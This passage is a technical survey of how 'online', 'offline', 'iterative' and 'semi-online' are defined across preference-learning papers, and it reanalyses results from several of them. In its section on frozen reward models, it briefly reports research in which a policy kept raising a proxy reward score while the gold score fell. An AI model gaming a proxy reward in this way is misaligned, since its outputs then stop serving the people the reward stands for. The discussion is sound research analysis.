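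Some theoretical work uses "online" only for training that involves interaction with people. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, define the offline setting as learning from an existing dataset "without further interactions with the human". They therefore use the term "offline PPO" for PPO that optimizes a fixed reward function, which would be a contradiction under Guo and colleagues' definition. Xiong and colleagues don't always require a human, though, since they also describe their own algorithm as using a signal from an external model or a person.

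The best-known practical example is iterated online RLHF, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2022 in the work behind the Claude models. Guo and Xiong describe it as a cycle:

1. Researchers train the best policy they can on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. The policy writes new responses, people compare them, and the new comparisons join the old ones.
3. Researchers train a new reward model on the enlarged collection, use it to train a new policy, and return to collecting comparisons.

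According to Xiong and colleagues, crowdworkers talked to the latest models in cycles that typically took about a week. Each new policy started from the initial model rather than the previous policy. The responses to be compared came from models saved at different points in training, because RLHF makes a model's output less varied and people learn little from comparing nearly identical responses.

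Meta's Llama 2 project followed a similar cycle but began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the data throughout. Xiong and colleagues call this combination of existing and new data "hybrid" learning.

Researchers collect new human comparisons during training because the initial model rarely writes excellent responses. A reward model trained on its output has few examples from which to learn to rank excellent responses. Later policies write better responses, so comparisons of their output improve the reward model in the quality range it will score next.

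Guo and Xiong suggest that frequent human feedback may also reduce the need to keep the policy close to the reference model. They report a penalty strength of 0.001 for the Claude project, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's InstructGPT, where most comparisons came from the initial model. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

The reward model stays fixed during each cycle's PPO run, so a single run is ordinary RLHF with a frozen reward model. People's judgements of a policy affect training only through the next reward model, and this update happens repeatedly over the project. In iterated online RLHF, "online" therefore describes the project as a whole and doesn't have to hold for any one optimization run.

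*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses "online" in a similar way, but with a stronger model in place of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments and also acts as the proxy reward model. Claude Opus 4.5, the expert, gives written feedback to the proxy. The paper calls this expert feedback "online" and counts how many expert samples each method needs.

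Their baseline trains on the proxy's scores without the expert's feedback. At the other extreme, they train directly on the expert's scores, which shows the best achievable result but isn't practical for normal training. If the policy writes the responses during training, all three arrangements are online under Guo and colleagues' definition, so the definition doesn't capture the difference the experiment measures.

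### Sampling from the policy, whatever the labels

Some papers use "online" without referring to labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* explains online preference learning by citing the original RLHF, which trains on samples from the policy. It also calls DPO offline solely because of where the responses come from.

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the phrase "online RLHF (i.e., PPO)" without any condition on whether the reward model is updated.

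This usage rarely leads to a different classification from Guo and colleagues' definition, because new responses usually need new labels. The two can differ when a method has no judge. For example, a researcher could pair each new response from the policy with a human-written answer and always count the human answer as better. The run would then sample from the policy at every step without collecting any preference judgments.

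The main problem is that "online" then adds nothing to "on-policy". A reader of such a paper learns that the policy wrote the responses but still has to find out what judged them.

### Is RLHF with a frozen reward model offline?

In an appendix to their survey, Gao and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of "online" for preference learning. They say some researchers doubt whether a fixed reward model can represent the environment, and therefore classify RLHF with such a model as offline. Gao and colleagues cite only the *Alignment Guidebook* for this view.

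Shangmin Guo co-wrote the guidebook and is first author on the paper that calls the same step of RLHF "consistently online". The guidebook and the paper appeared within two months of each other in early 2024.

Guo and Xiong list PPO with a fixed reward model as "on-policy but offline". If researchers train a separate reward model for each new policy, by having the oracle or an approximator label that policy's responses, they call PPO online. Their reasoning can be set out as three premises:

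1. Online learning means interacting with the environment during training.
2. In preference training, the environment is human preference.
3. A frozen reward model is a function of comparisons that people made before training.

It follows that a run with no other judge never interacts with its environment, and so it is offline.

Gao and colleagues report the argument as a claim about accuracy, that a static model can't consistently reflect the environment. But the guidebook's main point is that training no longer queries the oracle. By that reasoning, a run with a frozen reward model would be offline even if the model were perfectly accurate. Guo and Xiong discuss inaccuracy separately, as the reason the distinction matters in practice.

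#### Does new text count as interaction?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is online if it collects new experience. The policy in RLHF generates new responses at every step, so by this definition it is online regardless of how the reward model was built. Guo and Xiong acknowledge that their usage "differs from the RL literature".

But unlike the pendulum agent, a language model receives no new information about the world until something judges its text, so there is little reason to count sampling alone as interaction with an environment.

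The researchers who call RLHF online mostly don't rely on it either. Guo and colleagues start from the definition in the tutorial by Levine and colleagues and describe online learning as a cycle of action, feedback and learning. They agree with the guidebook that feedback is necessary, but differ on whether a reward model's score is feedback from the environment.

#### Is the environment human preference?

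Gao and colleagues avoid this question by defining a reward model's output as a signal from the environment, for "the sake of simplicity and clarity". Under this definition, RLHF is online and DPO is offline. Classifying DPO as offline conflicts with the body of their survey, where they say that DPO can be online if an evaluator judges newly generated responses. The definition also only establishes how one survey uses a word, so it gives no reason to reject the premise.

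Lambert's description of standard reinforcement learning suggests a better objection. He writes that the reward is a static part of the environment that the agent's designer can't change. The pendulum's reward could be a fixed formula, and the agent would still be learning online. The reward model is also fixed during a PPO run. It is the $r$ in the RLHF objective, and training can compute its exact value for any response, so the objective requires no other reward information.

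However, the reward model fits only half of Lambert's description. It's static during the run, but its designers trained it and can train another if it turns out to be wrong. It can be wrong only because it stands in for something else. The premise is true if the goal of training is to satisfy people, and false if it is to maximize the learned score.

These goals can diverge widely. Guo and Xiong cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper in which a "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers. A proxy reward model was trained on the gold model's labels for the initial policy's responses. When a policy was then trained against the proxy, both scores rose at first. Once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

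Guo and Xiong add that in most of the literature they knew in 2024, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and initial policies exceeded 20. The divergence is an average of log-ratios, so some responses must have a log-ratio of at least 20. The trained policy is at least $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely to generate those responses as the initial policy, so a human comparison dataset sampled from the initial policy would be very unlikely to contain them.

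#### Does a frozen reward model only repeat old comparisons?

A reward model usually starts as a pre-trained language model. It can use what it learned in pre-training to score kinds of responses that no labeller ever compared, so its scores reflect more than the old comparisons. But pre-training also ended before the run began, so it adds no new information during the run. The labels still can't contain more information about people's preferences than the reward model's training data did, as Swamy and colleagues point out.

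The theory in Xiong and colleagues shows what this means for learning. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features of a response, $\phi(x,a)$, with unknown weights. A collection of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ gives the matrix

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} = \lambda I + \sum_{(x,a^1,a^2) \in \mathcal{D}} \big(\phi(x,a^1) - \phi(x,a^2)\big)\big(\phi(x,a^1) - \phi(x,a^2)\big)^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If two new responses differ in their features by $v$, the uncertainty about which is better is $\sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1} v}$, up to a constant.

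Suppose there are two features, accuracy and politeness, and $\lambda$ is 1. People have compared 99 pairs of responses, each differing by 1 in accuracy and not at all in politeness. The matrix then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, for a new pair that differs only by 1 in accuracy, and 1 for a pair that differs only by 1 in politeness.

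Now the policy starts writing responses that differ in politeness, and the frozen reward model scores 10,000 such pairs. The uncertainty stays at 1, because all the scores come from weights fitted to the same 99 comparisons. If people compare 24 of the pairs, the second diagonal entry rises to 25 and the uncertainty falls to 0.2.

For the offline setting, Xiong and colleagues prove that the trained policy can fall short of another policy by at most an amount proportional to this kind of uncertainty, computed from the original comparisons. Their algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the learned reward, so that the policy gains less from responses that may score well only because the reward model is wrong. Real reward models aren't linear, so the exact bound doesn't apply to them, but the reason for the result still does, because scoring more text with a fixed function doesn't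 show where the function is wrong.

Only one of the three premises, the one about the environment, is seriously in doubt, and whether it holds depends on what the training is for. RLHF with a frozen reward model is online with respect to the reward model but offline with respect to people. A paper can make this clear by saying that a frozen reward model supplied new labels during training.

### Language-model judges

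Human labels at every update are rarely practical. Guo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour visibly changed after about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples at their batch size of 128. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes Guo and colleagues' use of a language-model judge to the prohibitive cost of human feedback, and describes the judge's verdicts as real-time feedback.

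Other papers apply "online" to the judge's output. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the judge's choice of the better response "online AI preference" and its score "online AI reward". They favour scores because they carry more information than a binary choice.

Like a reward model, a judge of this kind is normally frozen during training, and what it has learned about human preferences comes from earlier data. If that makes RLHF offline, it should make training with a language-model judge offline too.

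Guo and Xiong's statements imply that replacing one fixed reward model with another can turn an offline run into an online one, though they don't draw this conclusion. They classify online DPO as fully online because training queries an approximator of the oracle for every batch, and they allow the labeller to be a person or an AI system. Later in the guidebook, they list the language-model judge as one of five types of reward model.

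They could defend the distinction by saying that a language-model judge is a better approximation. The guidebook says that language models cope better with unfamiliar responses. Experiments by Guo and colleagues give this some support, since online DPO with a frozen reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the version with a language-model judge. But Guo and colleagues called both versions online DPO.

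A definition based on accuracy would also need a threshold. To decide when a reward model needs replacing, Guo and Xiong suggest measuring how far a policy can move before the reward model's accuracy drops below some level, such as 75%. The judge used by Guo and colleagues agreed with human labels 73% of the time on summaries and about 69% and 70% on two dialogue tasks, so it would have been below that level from the start.

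One advantage of a judge is that researchers can rewrite its instructions at any time, so training can reflect people's current wishes without a new set of comparisons. A run that keeps the same instructions throughout doesn't use this advantage.

It is even less clear whether "online" applies when the policy judges its own responses, as in self-rewarding language models. Guo and colleagues say that the policy gives itself "online feedback", while *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) describes the same method as providing rewards for a "generated offline dataset". The preference labels are new, because the responses had none before, but no outside source contributed to them.

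### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker can compare final answers with known solutions or run a program against a set of tests. Gao and colleagues count rules, people and reward models as sources of feedback. The outline of the ICML tutorial *Alignment for LLMs* has a separate part on verifiers, another name for such checkers.

The argument about frozen reward models doesn't easily carry over to math problems. Its second premise was that the environment is human preference, but preference is irrelevant when the aim is to get the right answer. Even if the checker is a few lines of code that never change, and the solutions have long been in the dataset, the checker still labels new responses correctly, however far the policy has moved from its starting point.

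A fixed label source can therefore still give training full access to its objective. A frozen reward model is a poor substitute for the environment because it only estimates that objective, and nobody corrects the estimate once the model is frozen.

This advantage holds only when passing the checker is the objective. If researchers want sound reasoning but the checker evaluates only the last line, a lucky guess gets the same label as a proof. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. In both cases the checker is a proxy for the objective, and running it on more responses won't reveal the errors it misses.

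Checkers also don't fully fit one of the formal definitions. Guo and colleagues define a function $f$ that always returns a winner and a loser, but a checker can't pick a winner between two correct responses unless another rule breaks the tie.

### Five label sources, four meanings

The table below covers runs in which the current policy writes every response and the source labels it during training. "Yes" means the run counts as online.

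| Label source | Current responses, labelled on the fly | Access to a preference oracle | New human comparisons on successive models | Sampling from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Yes for Gao and colleagues; no for Guo and Xiong | No | Yes |
| Reward model retrained during the project | Yes | Yes, if the retraining uses new labels from the oracle or an approximator | Yes, if people made the new comparisons | Yes |
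| Language-model judge | Yes | Yes, if a fixed judge counts as an approximator | No | Yes |
| Automatic checker | Yes | Yes, if the rule is the objective or approximates it | No | Yes |

If the responses are held constant, two of the four meanings give the same answer whether people, a model or a rule judged them. If older copies of the policy had written the responses instead, the columns for those two meanings would change from "yes" to "no", while the columns for oracle access and human comparisons could stay the same.

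When a team retrains its reward model, the answer also depends on where the new labels came from. The team could retrain the model every week on verdicts from the same language-model judge without collecting any new human comparisons.

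## Iterative and semi-online: how often the data are refreshed

Researchers call many methods that repeat part of training "iterative", but the parts they repeat are quite different. For example, one team might retrain its reward model every week.

In the simplest kind of iterative method, a round consists of generating responses, labelling them and training the policy on the result. Five things may change from one round to the next:

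1. The responses. In ProtAlign, the protein-design method of Hou and colleagues, the current policy writes new sequences in every round. The reference model stays as it was before preference training.
2. The labels. New responses need new labels, and the labelling rule can change too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, prompt the policy for a response worth 10 out of 10 and for a weaker one, and count the first as preferred without judging either. The score they request for the weaker response rises from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third, which makes the pairs harder to tell apart.
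3. The reward model. Iterated online RLHF trains a new one in every cycle.
4. The reference model. In sDPO, the policy from one stage becomes the reference model for the next.
5. The part of a fixed dataset in use. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adapts a method called competence-based curriculum learning to DPO. It controls how fast harder examples enter training and keeps the same reference model throughout.

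Many methods change several of these at once. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) collects preference data and trains with DPO in every cycle. If the policy also judges its own responses, as in self-rewarding methods, each policy update also changes the source of the labels.

### Stages over a fixed dataset

*sDPO* (Kim et al., 2024) splits the available preference data into chunks and runs DPO once on each. The model from each stage is both the starting policy and the reference model for the next. The method generates no new responses and collects no new labels.

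Replacing the reference model immediately changes the loss. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, training had reduced the loss on one pair from 0.69 to 0.55. If the current policy becomes the reference model, both log-ratios return to zero and the loss goes back to 0.69. The policy hasn't changed, but the pair has a stronger effect on its next update because the weight on the pair's gradient rises from 0.43 to 0.50. The loss also then measures distance from the new reference model, so over several stages the policy can move far from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model while staying close to each reference model in turn.

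Kim, Kim and colleagues tested sDPO on SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage used about 12,000 pairs from a dataset named OpenOrca, and the second about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. They put OpenOrca first because the starting model already ranked more of its pairs correctly. Their main measure was the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

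| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.51 |
| DPO on all the data at once | 72.67 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 |
| sDPO, easier dataset first | 74.31 |

The random split also replaces the reference model between stages, but it did no better than ordinary DPO, so in this test a newer reference model brought no gain by itself. Results improved only when the easier data came first. The DPO baseline pools the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same ordering would have worked with a single fixed reference model.

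A staged method also runs out of data. Kim, Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each reference model favoured the preferred responses in UltraFeedback by subtracting the log-probability of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The average was −38.60 for the SFT model and −25.10 after the first stage. It rose to 84.35 after the second stage, which trained on UltraFeedback. They read this as overfitting and warn against using a reference model on data it has already seen. If they are right, sDPO can use each chunk only once, whereas a method that generates its own responses can run for as many rounds as its developers' budget allows.

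Curri-DPO also works in stages. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, an external judge ranks four responses to each prompt from $R_1$, the best, to $R_4$, the worst. The best response is the preferred one in all three stages, and its opponent gets stronger:

- easy: $R_1$ against $R_4$
- medium: $R_1$ against $R_3$
- hard: $R_1$ against $R_2$

The policy at the end of each stage becomes the next reference model. The safety paper keeps this step but orders the pairs differently. It ranks all pairs in the dataset on a single, model-dependent scale of difficulty, instead of ranking them separately within each prompt.

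### Which of these count as iterative?

Meng and colleagues describe iterative training as updating the reference model with the latest policy *or* generating new preference pairs in each iteration. They mention it to say that their own work avoids it. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) use almost the same wording in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, also to say what they leave out. Under this description, sDPO and Curri-DPO are iterative, because either change is enough.

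The sDPO paper, however, contrasts its method with an "iterative pipeline" that generates new preference data. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise describe iterative DPO as training on the whole dataset, generating a new set of responses with the resulting model, and repeating the process. Xu and colleagues describe iterative methods as both continually updating the reference model and sampling new data from the current policy.

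Huang and colleagues propose SamS, which trains on a fixed preference dataset but uses a small additional network to choose 32 of the 64 pairs in each batch, based on the policy's current internal state. The part of the dataset in use therefore changes at every update. Huang and colleagues call their setting offline, but they also call the selection of pairs "iterative" and each batch a "training round". Any training that proceeds in batches is iterative in that sense, including ordinary DPO.

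| Method | Either change is enough | Requires new responses | Requires both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| sDPO and Curri-DPO | Yes | No | No |
| Competence-based curriculum | No | No | No |
| SamS | No | No | No |
| ProtAlign | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disagreement over sDPO matters because a reader who learns that an "iterative" method beat DPO might conclude that new responses helped, even though the method generated none.

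### The synchronization interval

For methods that do generate new responses, Lanchantin and colleagues place online and offline training at two ends of a scale. The scale is the synchronization interval, $s$, the number of update steps between refreshes of the model that generates responses. At $s = 1$, that model gets the latest parameters before every update, and training is online. At $s = \infty$, it is never refreshed, so the starting checkpoint generates all the responses and training is offline. They call the values in between "semi-online".

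The interval determines the policy lag, which climbs from 0 just after a refresh to $s - 1$ just before the next one. The average is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (s-1)}{s} = \frac{s-1}{2}$$

Suppose a team has 64,000 prompts and trains in batches of 64, so one pass over the prompts takes 1,000 steps. If the team generates new responses once per pass, $s$ is 1,000 and the mean lag is 499.5 steps. If it refreshes the generating model every 10 steps, the mean lag falls to 4.5 steps. Both runs are semi-online and use the same number of responses.

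An offline run of 1,500 steps has a finite mean lag of 749.5 steps, the same as with $s = 1{,}500$. The formula also assumes that the generating model has the newest parameters at each refresh and that no response waits in a queue. Asynchronous training can add further delay.

The interval $s$ applies only to the model that generates the responses. In sDPO the responses never change, so $s$ is infinite, but the reference model changes at every stage. In ProtAlign $s$ is finite and the reference model never changes. Lanchantin and colleagues either keep the reference model fixed or update it together with the generating model, depending on the experiment. A paper that gives only one interval therefore omits how often the other model is updated.

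### Equal lag, unequal drift

Lag is hard to interpret without the learning rate, which also affects how far the policy drifts between refreshes. Two runs with $s = 10$ both have a mean lag of 4.5 steps, even if one uses half the learning rate of the other. But if their gradients are similar, the run with the lower learning rate could refresh every 19 steps, for a mean lag of 9, and its policy would still drift no further than the other's.

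Learning rates can also change within a project. Xu and colleagues found they had to lower theirs in the second and third rounds. If all three rounds were the same length, each would have the same mean lag, but the policy would probably drift most in the first.

Even an equal learning rate isn't enough. Lanchantin and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. For a steady gradient $g$, the size of one step is roughly

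$$\eta \, \frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. They used the same $\eta$, $10^{-6}$, for both of their tasks, but set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for mathematics and $10^{-8}$ for instruction following. For a gradient of $10^{-5}$, the first setting gives a step of about $0.09\eta$ and the second a step of almost $\eta$. With the same lag and the same learning rate, this parameter would move 11 times as far on one task as on the other. Real gradients vary, so the factor is only an illustration. Lanchantin and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ because it made DPO less likely to diverge suddenly.

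### What happened when one team varied the interval

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run in their main comparison from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it with DPO at several values of $s$, and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) at $s = 1$ only. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

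The labels for mathematics problems from NuminaMath came from Math-Verify, a program that recognizes different ways of writing the same answer. Each training batch held 64 prompts. In testing, each model generated 50 solutions to every problem, and the table gives its average accuracy in percent, with the standard error in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
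| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

On the NuminaMath test set, cutting the mean lag from 49.5 steps to zero raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the error. Offline DPO was about 3 points behind all three of these runs. On Math500, the gap is similar and there is no consistent trend between $s = 100$ and $s = 1$. The errors on AMC23 are too large to say much about any of the differences. All of these errors measure only the randomness of sampling solutions from a finished model, not how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

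For instruction following, the frozen reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses to the 1,000 WildChat prompts. Training lasted 1,500 steps with batches of 32. Lanchantin and colleagues compared the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, each with two versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

Two column headings in their published table seem to be swapped. The column headed AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge has two-sided intervals, which according to the caption are used only for Arena-Hard, and the next column has the single standard errors that belong to AlpacaEval. A later table in the same paper confirms the swap, since it lists the starting model at 32.0 and online DPO at 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o. The scores below follow the corrected headings.

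| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.55) | 21.3 (−2.2, +1.7) | 27.8 (−2.1, +1.8) |
| DPO, offline | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.68) | 38.3 (−2.8, +2.2) | 38.2 (−2.1, +2.9) |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.62) | 59.4 (−1.6, +1.4) | 43.0 (−1.6, +1.6) |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.49) | 60.7 (−1.9, +2.4) | 49.8 (−2.2, +2.2) |
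| DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.53) | 60.1 (−1.8, +1.6) | 50.4 (−1.7, +1.9) |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.40) | 55.0 (−1.7, +1.8) | 54.3 (−1.5, +1.6) |

The mix-up also seems to have affected the paper's text, which reports that online DPO improved on offline DPO by 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard, averaged over the judges. Those averages match the printed headings. With the corrected headings, the averages are about 58% and 44%, so the conclusion stays the same.

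Offline DPO is again well behind in most columns, by a much larger margin than in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the semi-online and online results as similar, which is true of three columns. But on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, the run with $s = 10$ scored 43.0 and the online run 50.4, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. With the other judge, the two models scored less than a point apart on the same benchmark, so the gap may reflect the choice of judge more than the policy lag.

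Response length also complicates the comparison, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores and responses grew longer over time in the online and semi-online runs. AlpacaEval's win rates correct for length, and the team also corrected for it when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

#### The reference model changed too

The runs in the mathematics comparison differed in their reference models as well as in $s$. The semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model together with the generating model, while the offline run kept it fixed. The gap between offline DPO and $s = 100$ could therefore come from newer responses, a newer reference model or both.

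The reference model seems to have mattered. When Lanchantin and colleagues left it fixed during online DPO on mathematics, response lengths could collapse, and the validation reward fell with them. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and the unstable run eventually produced extremely short ones. They also cite *BPO* (2024), in which Wenda Xu and colleagues found that semi-online DPO could beat on-policy DPO if the reference model was refreshed more often.

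In the instruction-following runs, the reference model stayed fixed at every value of $s$. Those results are therefore better evidence than the mathematics results that refreshing the responses helps, even though their benchmarks, unlike the mathematics tests, depend on a judge's opinion.

#### Between 100 steps and never

In these experiments, the model learned from slightly outdated responses with little loss in performance, but it did much worse when the responses were never refreshed. The experiments don't show at what refresh interval the larger loss begins, because Lanchantin and colleagues tested nothing between $s = 100$ and a fully offline run for mathematics, and nothing between $s = 10$ and offline for instruction following. A method that refreshes its responses every 1,000 steps falls in the untested range.

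They tried $s = 100$ for instruction following but found it too unstable with that task's settings. These included the smaller $\epsilon$, which allows larger steps, and a smaller $\beta$, which holds the policy less closely to the reference model. The run would also have gone through the 1,000 prompts about three times between refreshes. Any of these could have contributed to the instability, so 100 steps isn't a safe interval in general.

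All the runs used one starting model of one size, which the team acknowledges as a limitation. The team ran GRPO only at $s = 1$, so the results don't measure how well it performs with lag.

Even so, a longer interval has an obvious attraction. The generating model doesn't change between refreshes, so many machines can write the responses for the whole interval in parallel. The saving depends on the implementation and grows with $s$. (One sentence in the paper credits *reducing* $s$ with this advantage, but the later discussion of efficiency has it the right way round.)

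### Where semi-online ends and iterative begins

Lanchantin and colleagues treat "semi-online" and "iterative" as synonyms in their introduction, but distinguish them when they define $s$. There, an iterative method refreshes its responses after a full pass over the dataset, while a semi-online method may refresh them much more often.

Under the second usage, the classification depends on the size of the dataset. The mathematics training set has about 257,000 problems, excluding those set aside for validation and testing, so one pass in batches of 64 would take about 4,000 steps. With $s = 100$, the generating model is refreshed about 40 times per pass, which is more often than in iterative DPO. One pass over the 1,000 WildChat prompts takes only about 32 steps, so iterative DPO would refresh its responses more often there than a semi-online run with $s = 100$.

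It's easier to treat iterative DPO as a case of semi-online training where $s$ equals the length of a pass. There is then no need to distinguish the two terms, provided the paper reports $s$.

Hou and colleagues don't distinguish between "iterative" and "semi-online" either. They call ProtAlign semi-online and title its procedure an "iterative training algorithm". In each round the policy writes sequences, a set of fixed predictors scores properties such as solubility, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs for several steps. Because these stages are separate, the predictors, which take a lot of compute, don't have to run during training. Hou and colleagues justify the design by citing Lanchantin and colleagues for the claim that semi-online training is as effective as online training. Those experiments are limited support for the design because they used one language model, while ProtAlign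 trains a protein model that can fill in a sequence in any order.

### "Semi-online" for agents that operate a screen

Researchers who train agents to use apps and websites have given "semi-online" a different meaning. *UI-S1* (2025) introduces "Semi-online Reinforcement Learning" for agents that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs). According to *SOLAR-RL* (2026), UI-S1 simulates online attempts at a task using recordings of earlier ones. When the agent departs from the recording, a component called the Patch Module corrects the deviation.

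When the agent taps something in an app, it can't work out for itself what screen will come next, so the simulation supplies one. Ordinary text generation doesn't have this problem. Practising on live apps is slow and expensive. A fixed recording costs less, but it contains only the screens that followed the recorded actions.

Here "semi" means that recordings partly replace the agent's contact with its environment, whatever the age of the parameters that choose its actions. An agent could practise on recordings with its parameters refreshed before every update, so that $s = 1$, and still be semi-online in this sense. *SOLAR-RL* builds on the same approach and adds a more detailed way of assigning credit to individual steps. Neither use of the term implies the other, so a search for "semi-online" will turn up both GUI agents and DPO runs with $s = 10$.

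## Methods that fit the terms badly

Some methods don't fit any of the usual headings, because they mix authors, skip the judging or restart the policy partway through. A record with five fields can describe them without first deciding what to call them:

1. who wrote each response
2. the policy lag
3. the label source, and whether anything updates it
4. the refresh schedule
5. the reference model

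Six methods from 2023 and 2024 show where these fields get hard to fill in.

### RSO: a filter between the model and its data

Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) starts from a worry about what DPO estimates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO tries to recover the optimal policy from labelled pairs, and that the optimal policy itself should ideally have written those pairs. Nobody has that policy before training, so RSO imitates its output:

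1. Researchers train a ranking model on human comparisons. In the experiments it had 11 billion parameters and agreed with human labels about 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue.
2. The SFT model, with 770 million parameters, writes 64 responses to each prompt.
3. A random filter that favours high scores keeps 8 of them.
4. The ranking model labels pairs of the surviving responses, and the policy trains on these with DPO or a similar loss.

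The filter accepts a response $y$ with probability

$$\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is its score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so a response that scores one point below the best survives 14% of the time. A very small $\beta$ would keep only the top scorers, and a very large one would keep everything.

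Suppose the SFT model writes A and B equally often, and A scores 1 and B scores 0. The filter keeps every A and 14% of the Bs, so A makes up 88% of the accepted responses. (This ignores a rule against accepting the same response twice, which matters little when there are many possible responses.) In this example the filter works as intended, because the exact solution of the RLHF objective also gives A a probability of 88%.

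The SFT model generated all the data, but the surviving responses follow a distribution that doesn't match any existing model's. This makes policy lag a misleading measure. At the first update the lag is zero, yet the update isn't on-policy, because the policy still writes A only half the time. If training raises that share to 80%, the lag has grown, but the divergence between the data and the policy has fallen from 0.33 nats to 0.02.

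Liu and colleagues call RSO an offline approach because the ranking model is used only before policy training begins. They also describe its sampling as "closer to on-policy online RLHF", but this is true only of the target distribution.

### SPIN: labels decided by authorship

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) needs no preference labels. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with an SFT dataset that has one good response to each prompt. In each iteration, the latest model generates a second response to each prompt. The dataset's response always counts as preferred and the model's as rejected. The policy then trains on these pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, using the model from the start of the iteration as the reference.

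Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's preferred responses as human, but in their experiments these responses came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its developers produced with OpenAI's models. Listing "a person" as the author of these responses would therefore fit the idea behind SPIN but not the experiments.

The rejected responses also come from more than one version of the model. Chen and colleagues generated 50,000 responses per iteration, and from the second iteration onwards they also kept the previous 50,000. Half of the rejected responses were therefore a full iteration old when training on them resumed, while the newer half started with a lag of zero. The lag is undefined for the preferred responses.

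The labelling rule works as long as the dataset's responses are better than the policy's. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy stops improving once it matches the distribution of the dataset. At that point both responses in a pair come from the same distribution, so the label is random. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with a gain of 2.66 points in the first iteration, 1.32 in the second and smaller gains after that.

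### Self-rewarding models: a judge that changes between rounds

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use one model as both author and judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 examples of answering instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring answers. The result, called $M_1$, then took part in a round of preference training:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
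2. $M_1$ wrote four responses to each.
3. $M_1$ scored every response out of 5, three times over, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The best and worst responses to a prompt became a pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO trained $M_1$ on 3,964 such pairs, which produced $M_2$.

Repeating the same steps with $M_2$ produced 6,942 pairs, and training on those produced $M_3$. With batches of 16, one pass over the first set takes 248 updates, so the lag rises from 0 to 247 and returns to 0 when $M_2$ starts generating the second set.

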